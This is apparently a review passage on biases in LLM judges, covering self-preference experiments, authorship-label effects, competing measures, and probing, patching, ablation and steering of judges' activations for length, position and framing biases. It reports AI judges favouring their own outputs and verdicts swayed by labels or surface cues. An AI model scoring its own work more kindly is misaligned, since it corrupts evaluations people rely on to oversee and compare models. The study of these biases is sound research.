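Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, found that models that were better at identifying their own summaries also favored them more. Pombal and colleagues looked for the same connection by asking the nine open models whether they had written each output.

| Task | Ratio when the judge recognized its output | Ratio when it did not |
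|---|---:|---:|
| LiveCodeBench | 1.88 | 0.72 |
| HealthBench | 1.01 | 0.78 |
| IFEval | 1.16 | 1.09 |

The contrast on LiveCodeBench is large, but recognition may be a result of the judge's favorable assessment instead of its cause. A judge may label programs as its own because it assesses them as correct, and it would then also pass them more often. A useful comparison would be the pass rate for other models' programs that a judge mislabels as its own, though a high rate would be consistent with either explanation.

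Changing the stated author while keeping the work the same separates the two explanations. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models each choose sets of 20 story elements from a list of 200. The same models then scored the sets for qualities such as originality and coherence. The models wrote no prose, so writing style could not reveal which model had chosen a set.

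Seven of the ten judges gave higher scores to their own sets when they didn't see who had made each one. After adjusting for the quality of each model's sets and the strictness of each judge, the average advantage was 0.18 points on a seven-point scale. The advantage fell to zero when the researchers excluded two judges whose scores barely varied, with at least 81% of their ratings for each quality falling on two adjacent scores. Such a judge can appear to favor itself if its own sets are weak, because it gives them its usual score when the adjustment predicts a lower one.

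Chae and colleagues then labeled sets as either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", and half of the labels were false. The same set scored 0.43 points higher when labeled as the judge's own than when labeled as another model's, whatever its actual source. Six of the ten judges both raised their scores for work labeled as their own and lowered them for work labeled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 showed only the increase, and GPT-5.5 showed only the decrease.

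Attributed authorship alone can therefore change a verdict. The effect also appeared with written research proposals, where the "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 on a ten-point scale but slightly lowered scores for feasibility. This supports half of the recognition account, that a judge treats work differently when it is labeled as the judge's own. It doesn't show that judges recognize their own work without a label. Unlabeled sets received no special treatment, but this is weak evidence about familiarity or style because the design removed the prose in which those would appear.

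Ansari and colleagues got an apparently opposite result when they showed the judges which model had written each medical answer. On the same 200 questions, self-preference fell from 1.24 places to 1.15. The judges favored their own answers even without names, so they must have been responding to something in the answers, and hiding the names does little to prevent self-preference.

The results may differ because the two experiments gave the judges different information. Chae and colleagues told each judge directly that the work was its own. Ansari and colleagues gave the name of a model, and a judge may not identify "GPT-5.6 Sol" as its own name. Names also carry reputations. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (Saraf and colleagues, 2025) found that the label "Claude" raised the scores given by three judges and the label "Gemini" lowered them.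 A judge that sees all eight names might give more credit to a rival with a good reputation, which would hide any extra credit it gave itself.

### Why different measures disagree

Ansari and colleagues calculated three measures from the same judgments. The first is how many places higher a judge ranks its own answer than the other judges rank it. The second makes the same comparison with scores from 0 to 5. The third is the share of competing answers that the judge ranks below its own.

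| Judge | Rank advantage (places) | Score advantage (points) | Competing answers ranked lower (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.94 | 0.32 | 89.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 99.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.73 | 0.64 | 30.2 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.32 | 0.00 | 18.8 |

GPT-5.6 Terra gives its own answers lower scores than other judges do, yet it ranks them above almost all other answers. Both can be true if Terra scores every answer harshly. The win rate, which is the share of other answers that a judge ranks below its own, has a different weakness because it doesn't account for how good the judge's answer is. Claude Opus 5 ranks its own answer above 99.4% of the others, but the other judges also rank that answer very highly.

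The rank advantage is the best of the three measures because it compares judges on the same answer and doesn't depend on how strictly they score. But it isn't comparable across judges. The other judges ranked Claude Opus 5's answers about second on average, so its advantage of 0.97 places is close to the largest it could have had, even though GPT-5.6 Sol's is three times as large.

The measure also picks up poor judging. The other judges ranked Qwen 3.8 27B's answers about seventh out of eight. A judge that ranked at random would place them at 4.5 on average, an advantage of 2.5 places. If Qwen 3.8 27B ranked at random on one question in eight and agreed with the others on the rest, it would show its entire advantage of 0.32 without any self-preference. Ansari and colleagues cite the Qwen judges as evidence that self-preference doesn't depend on the quality of a model's answers, but random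 ranking explains this judge's result equally well. It can't explain the results for Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Terra, because it would have moved their answers down. It could explain very little of GPT-5.6 Sol's advantage, because the other judges already placed Sol's answers at about 4.7 on average.

Ratios and differences can also rank judges in opposite orders. On LiveCodeBench, gpt-oss-120b passed 19.9% of its own failures and 3.3% of unrelated models' failures, a ratio of 6.0 and a difference of 16.6 points. For Llama 4 Maverick, the rates were 77.8% and 57.9%, which give a lower ratio of 1.3 but a larger difference of 19.9 points. The ratio better measures how selective a judge's mistakes are, while the difference measures how many extra mistakes it makes on its own work.

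Most of the disagreement about self-preference comes from measuring different things. Gold labels show how much of a judge's preference is not justified by quality, the Evaluator Quality Baseline shows how much of that unjustified preference depends on the response being the judge's own, and an authorship label shows the effect of telling the judge that it wrote the response. A judge can score high on one of these measures and zero on another without contradiction.

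Better quality and hard questions together explain much of what earlier studies called self-preference, and for many smaller judges they may explain all of it. They don't explain the large self-preference that remains in some bigger models, or related models' preference for one another's responses. Familiarity, shared style and repeated mistakes are plausible causes of what remains. It is also possible that judges recognize their own outputs, but this explanation has less support, because the only experiments that changed the author's apparent identity did so by telling the judge who wrote the response.

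An experiment could separate these explanations by rewriting a judge's wrong answers in another model's style, and the other model's versions of the same wrong answers in the judge's style. If the judge favored all the versions equally, it would probably be repeating its own mistake. If it preferred the versions in its own style, the cause could be either recognition or familiarity. To distinguish those two, the experiment would also need to vary the perplexity of the rewrites and mislabel who wrote some of them.

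## Measuring and changing the judge's internal activations

Rewriting a response or changing its stated author shows how the verdict depends on the input, but not how the judge computes that verdict. Researchers can study this computation in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They record the model's activations, change them as the model runs, and check whether the verdict changes. Only the developer can do this with a closed model.

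A language model processes text in a stack of layers, often several dozen. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, and every layer reads this list and adds its results to it. Within a layer, attention heads carry information from one token to another, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms each token's numbers separately.

### Four methods and three claims

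Let $h$ be the residual stream at one layer, just before the judge gives its verdict. Researchers have four main ways to study it.

- A *probe* is a small classifier that learns to predict something from $h$, such as which response has the gold label. It often has the form $P = \sigma(w^{\top}h + b)$, where training sets $w$ and $b$, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability. The judge itself doesn't change.
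- *Patching* replaces $h$ with activations from another run. In the February example, a researcher could run the judge with the bullets in response A, run it again with the bullets in response B, and copy activations from one run into the other. If the verdict changes, the copied activations contain enough to change it.
- *Ablation* removes something. The researcher either sets a component's output to zero or removes one direction, $h' = h - (u^{\top}h)u$, where $u$ is a list of numbers, scaled to length 1, that represents a property such as response length.
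- *Steering* adds more of a direction, $h' = h + \alpha u$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength.

If $h$ had only two numbers, $(3, 4)$, and $u$ were $(1, 0)$, ablation would give $(0, 4)$ and steering with $\alpha = 2$ would give $(5, 4)$.

In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) distinguish three claims that are easy to confuse: that a probe can decode some information from the judge's activations, that changing this information can change the verdict, and that the judge used it to reach the verdict. A judge's activations probably encode the length of each response, so a probe could decode length even if it had no effect on the verdict. Steering hard enough along the length direction might also flip the verdict, although length never varies that much in ordinary judging. Showing that the judge used length would require evidence that the length information in an ordinary run helped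 decide the verdict. Mukherjee and Sitaram offer evidence for the first two claims and say they have not shown the third.

### What a probe finds when the verdict is wrong

The paper's main test used 50 open-weight judges and the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the more attractive response is deliberately the worse one. With each judge's verdicts averaged over both answer orders, the judges agreed with the human labels on only 45.6% of pairs, which is worse than guessing. On LLMBar's easy pairs, the same judges' median agreement was 89%.

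Mukherjee and Sitaram then trained two kinds of probe on each judge's activations. The first uses only the early verdicts from a "logit lens", which applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer, as if the model had stopped there. It agreed with the labels on 75.8% of pairs. The second uses a compressed version of the residual stream itself and agreed on 84.6%.

Both probes could have learned to choose the shorter response, which is correct about 80% of the time on this benchmark. To test this, the researchers used regression to remove the influence of nine surface features, including length, position and formatting, before training the probes. The stronger probe still reached 68.6% accuracy, compared with 50.7% when they shuffled the labels. On a subset of pairs balanced for length, a probe reached 68.4% and the judge's verdicts 48.2%.

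Length therefore explains much, but not all, of the 84.6%. The remaining 68.6% may still include effects of unmeasured surface features, or effects that a regression on the nine features doesn't capture.

The probe also has an advantage over the judge because it learns from the benchmark's human labels. Suppose a judge's activations encode both how polished a response is and whether it follows the instruction, but the judge gives polish too much weight. A probe trained on the labels would learn to rely on instruction-following instead. The judge's fault would then be weighing information badly, which is different from lacking the information or failing to express a preference it has already formed.

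JudgeBench is a useful comparison because many of the judge's errors there seem to come from questions it can't answer. The stronger probe scored 54.8% on JudgeBench, almost the same as the order-averaged verdicts (54.5%). This is consistent with the judge lacking the necessary knowledge, although a small probe can also miss information that the activations encode in a more complicated form.

### Length as a warning score

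Training a probe takes human labels and access to the model's activations, so it would help to know in advance where a probe is likely to improve on the judge's verdict. Mukherjee and Sitaram propose the surface-confound score for this. They train a classifier to predict the human label from response length alone, and the score is its accuracy on pairs it hasn't seen. A score near 50% means that length doesn't help predict which response is better.

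| Benchmark | Length-only classifier (%) | Verdict, one order (%) | Verdict, both orders (%) | Weaker probe (%) | Stronger probe (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| RewardBench 2 | 96 | 62.0 | 68.4 | 84.0 | 90.7 |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 80 | 48.3 | 45.6 | 75.8 | 84.6 |
| RewardBench, easy | 77 | 69.0 | 81.5 | 86.8 | 87.9 |
| MT-Bench | 62 | 62.6 | 69.7 | 73.9 | 75.6 |
| Arena | 59 | 56.6 | 61.6 | 62.3 | 63.1 |
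| JudgeBench | 52 | 51.6 | 54.5 | 54.0 | 54.8 |
| PKU-Safe | 51 | 56.4 | 60.8 | 62.2 | 64.7 |
| HH-RLHF | 49 | 55.1 | 58.2 | 56.3 | 55.5 |

Across the eight benchmarks, the score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the weaker probe's gain over the single-order verdict. Mukherjee and Sitaram suggest, as a rule of thumb, using probes when the score is about 75% or higher.

The length-only classifier beats the weaker probe on adversarial LLMBar, 80% to 75.8%, and beats both probes on RewardBench 2, because length predicts the label so well on these benchmarks. It would be a poor judge elsewhere, since it scores only 52% on JudgeBench.

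The correlation of 0.90 is less surprising given that the probe and the length-only classifier learn from the same labels, and that a probe can probably read length from the activations. Wherever length predicts the label, the probe can gain just by using length. The warning score therefore predicts where a trained probe will do better on that benchmark, but a high score doesn't show that the judge had the right answer and failed to express it. Correlating the score with the probe's gain after removing the surface features would test that better.

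Some of the gain also comes from correcting position bias. Averaging the verdict over both orders needs no labels and gives about two-fifths of the weaker probe's average improvement over the single-order verdict. On the four benchmarks where length is least informative, the probe and the order-averaged verdict are within two percentage points of each other.

Probes don't transfer easily either. A probe trained on other judges raised a new judge's agreement with the labels by 8 points on LLMBar, but lowered it by 1 point on JudgeBench and 3 on RewardBench 2. Moving a probe to a different benchmark without new labels failed outright. We'd expect this if the probes partly learn patterns specific to one benchmark, such as short responses being labeled as better.

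With the same 256 labels for each method, the weaker probe averaged 68.2% over six judges and four benchmarks. Telling the judge to ignore length and position gave 61.7%, and taking the majority of five verdicts gave 58.1%. Fine-tuning can do better than a probe, though. In a separate comparison with equal numbers of labels, probes raised average accuracy from 55.0% to 63.4%, while LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs relatively little compute, raised it to 72.4%.

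Mukherjee and Sitaram also used the probe's choices as training data for a small model. On LLMBar, the model agreed with the human labels on 78.7% of held-out pairs, compared with 46.3% after training on the judge's verdicts and 82.5% after training on human labels. But a model that only preferred short responses would score about 80% on such pairs, so this doesn't show that the small model learned to recognize quality from the probe's choices.

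### No gain on rubric scoring

When a judge scores one response at a time, there is no second response to compare for length or order. Mukherjee and Sitaram therefore predicted that probes would have no advantage over the judges' own scores in this format. They tested this on two sets of Indian-language responses that people had scored against written criteria, with 50 judges on one set and 44 on the other. The probes did no better than the judges' scores.

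The null result makes the general claim more credible, because it shows that the method doesn't find a gain everywhere. The explanation for the null result is less certain. Judges can also favor long responses when they score them one at a time, so removing the second response doesn't remove every surface cue. Each set also had only 80 human scores. The reported rank correlations are between −0.053 and 0.017. If these are correlations with the human scores rather than differences between two correlations, then neither the judges nor their activations tracked human opinion, and a probe would have had nothing to recover, regardless of surface cues.

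Mukherjee and Sitaram also cite a contrary result from LAGER (Lai, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), which combines a judge's score probabilities from several layers without training a probe. LAGER improved agreement with people on single responses. Mukherjee and Sitaram suggest that reading the activations helps whenever the judge's output stage causes the error, and that surface cues are only one way this can happen.

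### Finding the components that change a verdict

To see where a verdict forms, the researchers patched the residual stream at different depths in 41 judges. Patching first changed the verdict reliably at a median depth of 58% of the layers, while the verdict was first readable with the logit lens at about 91%. In a judge with 40 layers, these depths would be around layers 23 and 36. In 34 of the 39 judges with both measurements, patching changed the verdict at an earlier layer than the one where the lens first revealed it.

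So the middle layers can contain enough information to determine the verdict before that information is in a form the output step can use. This doesn't mean the judge has reached a verdict by then, because patching replaces everything in the residual stream at that point, including information about the responses that later layers may still have to process. The judges whose verdicts patching could change earliest were no more likely to benefit from a probe ($\rho = 0.06$), which is a good reason to treat decoding and causal influence separately.

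Researchers often use direct logit attribution to look for important components. It measures how much each component's output adds directly to the model's raw score for each possible verdict. The method is quick because it needs no new runs, but it doesn't measure the effects a component has through later components.

Suppose a head adds 0.5 points directly to the score for response A, and also supplies information that causes a later MLP to add 2 points to the score for response B. Attribution would show only the head's direct effect of 0.5 points in favor of A. Removing the head would eliminate both effects and shift the score difference by 1.5 points toward A, so the head's total effect favors B.

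Mukherjee and Sitaram compared components' attribution scores with the effect of removing them and found a correlation of only 0.31. They estimate that 82% of the biased effect was indirect, passing through other components. Attribution scores peaked around layer 30, while removal had the largest effect around layer 18. An evaluator who removed only the components with the highest attribution scores could easily miss those with the largest effect.

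Removal tests identified a small set of attention heads as a more convincing source of position bias. Ablating these heads reduced the bias by 33% to 54%, compared with about 3% for random heads. Ablating heads chosen on one benchmark also reduced the bias on others by 51%. Position is an unusually good property to study this way because a researcher can swap two responses without changing their wording.

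### When the output format changes the verdict

*TrustJudge* found that a judge can contradict itself when it scores responses in one format and chooses between them in another. Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause inside five open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*. In one of their examples, two sentences both describe a boy jumping into a lake. Gemma 3 12B rated their similarity 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. These answers don't strictly conflict, since a judge could require more than a 3 for a "Yes", but both seem to understate the similarity.

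Feldhus and colleagues traced each model's *circuits*, the connections between components that carry the difference between a high and a low rating. They ran each model on matched inputs that should receive different ratings, ranked the connections by estimated importance, and patched the top-ranked ones from one run into the other. In 21 of 25 combinations of model and task, patching at most 200 connections recovered nearly all of the difference.

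The circuits for rating and for yes-or-no classification overlapped, mostly in the middle and later layers. Feldhus and colleagues call the shared part the Latent Evaluator and the parts specific to one format Task Formatters. They propose that the Latent Evaluator produces a stable judgment and that the Task Formatters sometimes distort that judgment before it reaches the output.

To test this, they recorded the shared part's activations while the model rated a good input, then copied them into a run where it classified a bad one. If the shared part carries the judgment, the answer should change from "No" to "Yes".

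| Task | Qwen2.5 7B (%) | Qwen2.5 14B (%) | Llama 3.1 8B (%) | Gemma 3 12B (%) | Gemma 3 27B (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Grammar | 100.0 | 91.7 | 25.0 | 14.9 | 0.0 |
| Entailment | 99.1 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 3.7 | 0.7 |
| Similarity | 100.0 | 5.1 | – | 50.0 | 96.8 |
| Reviews | 66.4 | 31.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| RewardBench | 100.0 | 41.2 | 22.2 | 7.7 | 5.3 |

The result for Qwen2.5 7B is striking, but the answer changed more than 90% of the time in only six of the table's 24 combinations, and less than 10% of the time in 11. Feldhus and colleagues think the formatters in the other models don't respond to the copied pattern. They acknowledge that the pattern itself might be specific to the rating format in those models, which would undermine the idea of a shared judgment. Steering along a single direction still moved the ratings where copying the whole pattern failed, and they take this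 as evidence for their explanation. The evidence for a shared judgment is strong for Qwen2.5 7B but tentative for the other models.

The shared part is also used for more than judging. Ablating it made the ratings collapse, and in four of the five models it lowered scores on tests of factual knowledge less than ablating an equally large random set of components did, with one exception. But Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy on clinical questions still fell from 78% to 48% (to 20% with random components). Gemma 3 12B's accuracy fell from 79% to 18%, much further than with random components (to 56%).

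If the formatting stage does cause many contradictions, an evaluator could bypass it by reading the judgment from the activations. Feldhus and colleagues did this using a single direction in the activations and no human labels. On small sets of preference data, this method did better than the written rating for four of the five models. On one-to-five-star reviews, averaging the possible ratings, weighted by the model's probability for each, worked better.

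### Removing a bias without improving the judge

Mukherjee and Sitaram also found a direction that represents length in each judge's residual stream. Removing it changed their measure of length bias from 0.41 to −0.11, so the judges went from clearly preferring longer responses to slightly preferring shorter ones. The judges' agreement with human labels did not change.

For anyone trying to repair a judge, the most important result is that removing the direction that controlled length bias made the judges no more accurate, even though the bias was large. To see how this can happen, suppose length decides a judge's verdict on 100 pairs, and the longer response is right in 50 of them. The bias then causes 50 errors. If the judge can only guess once the bias is gone, it will still make about 50 errors, though on a different set of pairs.

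We might expect better results on a set like adversarial LLMBar, where the shorter response is usually right, but even there the judge has to use something better than length. The probe results suggest that the activations contain useful information, but removing a bias doesn't make the judge use that information. Similarly, when researchers retrained judges against surface biases, the bias fell but accuracy on ordinary pairs stayed almost the same.

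### Steering scores in both directions

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, studied seven biases in judges that score single answers from 1 to 10. They took 4,500 answers and made versions that differed only in framing, such as one with an added note that most reviewers disliked the answer. With Llama 3.1 8B as the judge, such negative notes lowered the score by 1.56 points on average, while an emotional tone lowered it by 0.07. Human raters found the answers equally good with and without several of these notes.

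They then looked for a direction in the activations that represents each bias, using Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 14B and Gemma 3 12B. If $x$ is the original answer and $x'$ the version with the note, each pair gives a difference

$$\Delta h = h(x') - h(x),$$

and one way to find the direction is to take a robust average of these differences. Xu and colleagues used only pairs whose score moved by at least 2 points in the expected direction. They argue that if the score didn't move, there is no scoring failure to explain.

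This choice makes the signal clearer but harder to interpret. All the pairs used to fit a negative bias have a large drop in score, so the direction may partly represent "give a lower score" rather than the note. Comparing these pairs with pairs that had the same note but kept their score would help separate the two.

In steering experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, adding the direction to an ordinary answer's activations lowered its score, as the note would have. Subtracting it from a biased answer's activations moved the score back toward the original. The table gives the size of the shift from adding a direction, measured as the average distance that scores must move to turn one distribution into the other.

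| Negative cue | Its own direction (points) | Directions from other biases (points) | Random directions (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Most reviewers disliked the answer | 3.43 | 1.38 | 0.31 |
| The author is an extremist | 2.65 | 1.04 | 0.28 |
| The claims lack citations | 1.62 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Nobody has reviewed this AI output | 1.13 | 0.51 | 0.18 |

The fitted directions moved scores about six to 11 times as far as random ones of the same strength, so the effect isn't due to disturbing the model in general. But random directions are a weak control, because among thousands of dimensions they almost never line up with anything that affects the score. The directions from other biases are a better test, and they produced about two-fifths of the effect. Part of the effect Xu and colleagues found therefore seems to be common to many reasons for a low score.

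As another control to help identify that common part, a researcher could fit a direction to answers that lost points because someone had inserted a real mistake. If that direction changed scores just as much, the method would have found the judge's general representation of quality as well as its biases.

Xu and colleagues removed 45% to 54% of the bias by subtracting the direction, measured on answers not used to fit it. Asking another LLM to rewrite the answer without the cue removed only 9% to 15%. They didn't compare steering with deleting the note, because a user wouldn't know which answers contained one. But they steered only on answers whose scores they knew had fallen by at least 2 points, which a user wouldn't know either. Steering on every answer could raise scores that were already fair.

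Xu and colleagues claim only that the direction is *sufficient*, meaning that changing it can produce or reduce biased scores. A note might normally lower a score through other activations. To find out, a researcher would have to trace the route of the note's effect through the model and check whether blocking that route stops the effect.

### Predicting failures from activations

The same directions can help predict which scores will be unfair. For each answer, Xu and colleagues measured how far the activations at every layer pointed along the bias directions, and used these measurements to train a simple linear model to predict whether the judge would take off at least 1 point because of the framing. They tested the model on three benchmarks they had not used to find the directions or to train it.

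They report the result as AUC, the probability that the predictor ranks a randomly chosen failure above a randomly chosen fair score. Guessing gives 0.5. The linear model reached 0.82 on the unseen benchmarks, close to its 0.85 on familiar ones. A more complex model with more features did better during development (0.93) but worse on the unseen benchmarks (0.75), probably because it had learned details of the subjects it trained on. An LLM that read only the text scored about 0.63.

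The gap between 0.82 and 0.63 overstates the value of activations, because the text-based predictor was not trained on this judge's failures. The test used new questions but the same seven biases as the training data. Since a note about unhappy reviewers lowers scores far more than an emotional tone does, a predictor could do fairly well just by recognizing the kind of framing. A fairer comparison would train a text classifier on the same examples. Leaving one bias out of training would show whether activations can also be used to predict failures caused by a bias that nobody has named.

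### Naming what a head measures

Researchers may find components associated with a bias but give them the wrong name. Alam (2026), in *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, shows how easily this can happen. The models in the study answered questions that asked them to choose between social groups, such as whether men or women are more trustworthy. Written rules labeled an answer unfair if it chose a group and fair if it declined to choose. Although these models were not acting as judges, researchers could apply the method the study tests to a judge's biases.

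The method scores each attention head separately on unfair and fair answers, and treats heads that score high only on the unfair ones as sources of social bias. Alam suspected that these heads tracked answer length instead, because choosing a group takes few words and declining to choose takes many. To check, Alam rescored the heads by comparing long and short answers, regardless of fairness. The two sets of scores had a correlation of −0.950 in Qwen2.5 7B and −0.768 in Llama 3.1 8B, so the supposed bias heads were the ones least active in long answers. Four further controls supported the length explanation.

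All this evidence came from data in which unfair answers were nearly always short. Alam therefore kept the selected heads fixed and asked Qwen the same 60 questions with four different prompts. This produced some long unfair answers and some short fair ones.

| Prompt | Correlation of head score with length | Correlation of head score with unfair label |
|---|---:|---:|
| Answer directly | −0.68 | 0.78 |
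| Think step by step | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| Choose, then explain in detail | −0.28 | 0.39 |
| Answer in one short sentence | −0.03 | 0.73 |

If the heads tracked length, the correlations with length should have been strongly negative for every prompt. For the one-sentence answers, length explained only 1% of the variation in the head scores. Alam treats this as decisive, but those answers averaged ten tokens, so their length couldn't vary much. The comparison between prompts is more convincing, because head scores were high for the shortest answers (about 10 tokens) and the longest (about 384) but low for those in between (about 165). A simple length effect can't produce that pattern.

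The label correlations don't establish that the heads represent unfairness either. Of the 60 one-sentence answers, 59 were either unfair and named a group or fair and named none, so a head that responds to group names would look the same as one that responds to unfairness. The choice of prompt explained 64% of the variation in head scores, more than length or the label did. The prompts differed in both wording and answer format, so this result doesn't identify a single cause.

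Ablating the selected heads didn't make the answers fairer. Qwen's rate of unfair answers stayed close to the original 76% with one version of the selection and rose to 87% with another. The experiment was large enough to detect an effect, since ablating heads selected for the fair answers turned 8 of Qwen's fair answers and 13 of Llama's unfair and changed none in the other direction.

Alam also ablated ten random sets of heads from the same layers in Qwen. Nine of these sets left the output usable, and their unfairness rates ranged from 64% to 100%. A researcher who tried only one random set could have concluded that the selected heads were much better or much worse than chance.

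The only apparent success was in Llama, where one version of the selection lowered unfairness by 12.7 percentage points. Alam excluded this result because 31% of the answers no longer fit either label, which suggests that the ablation had damaged the model. A damaged judge could look less biased in the same way, especially if the software records an unreadable verdict as a tie.
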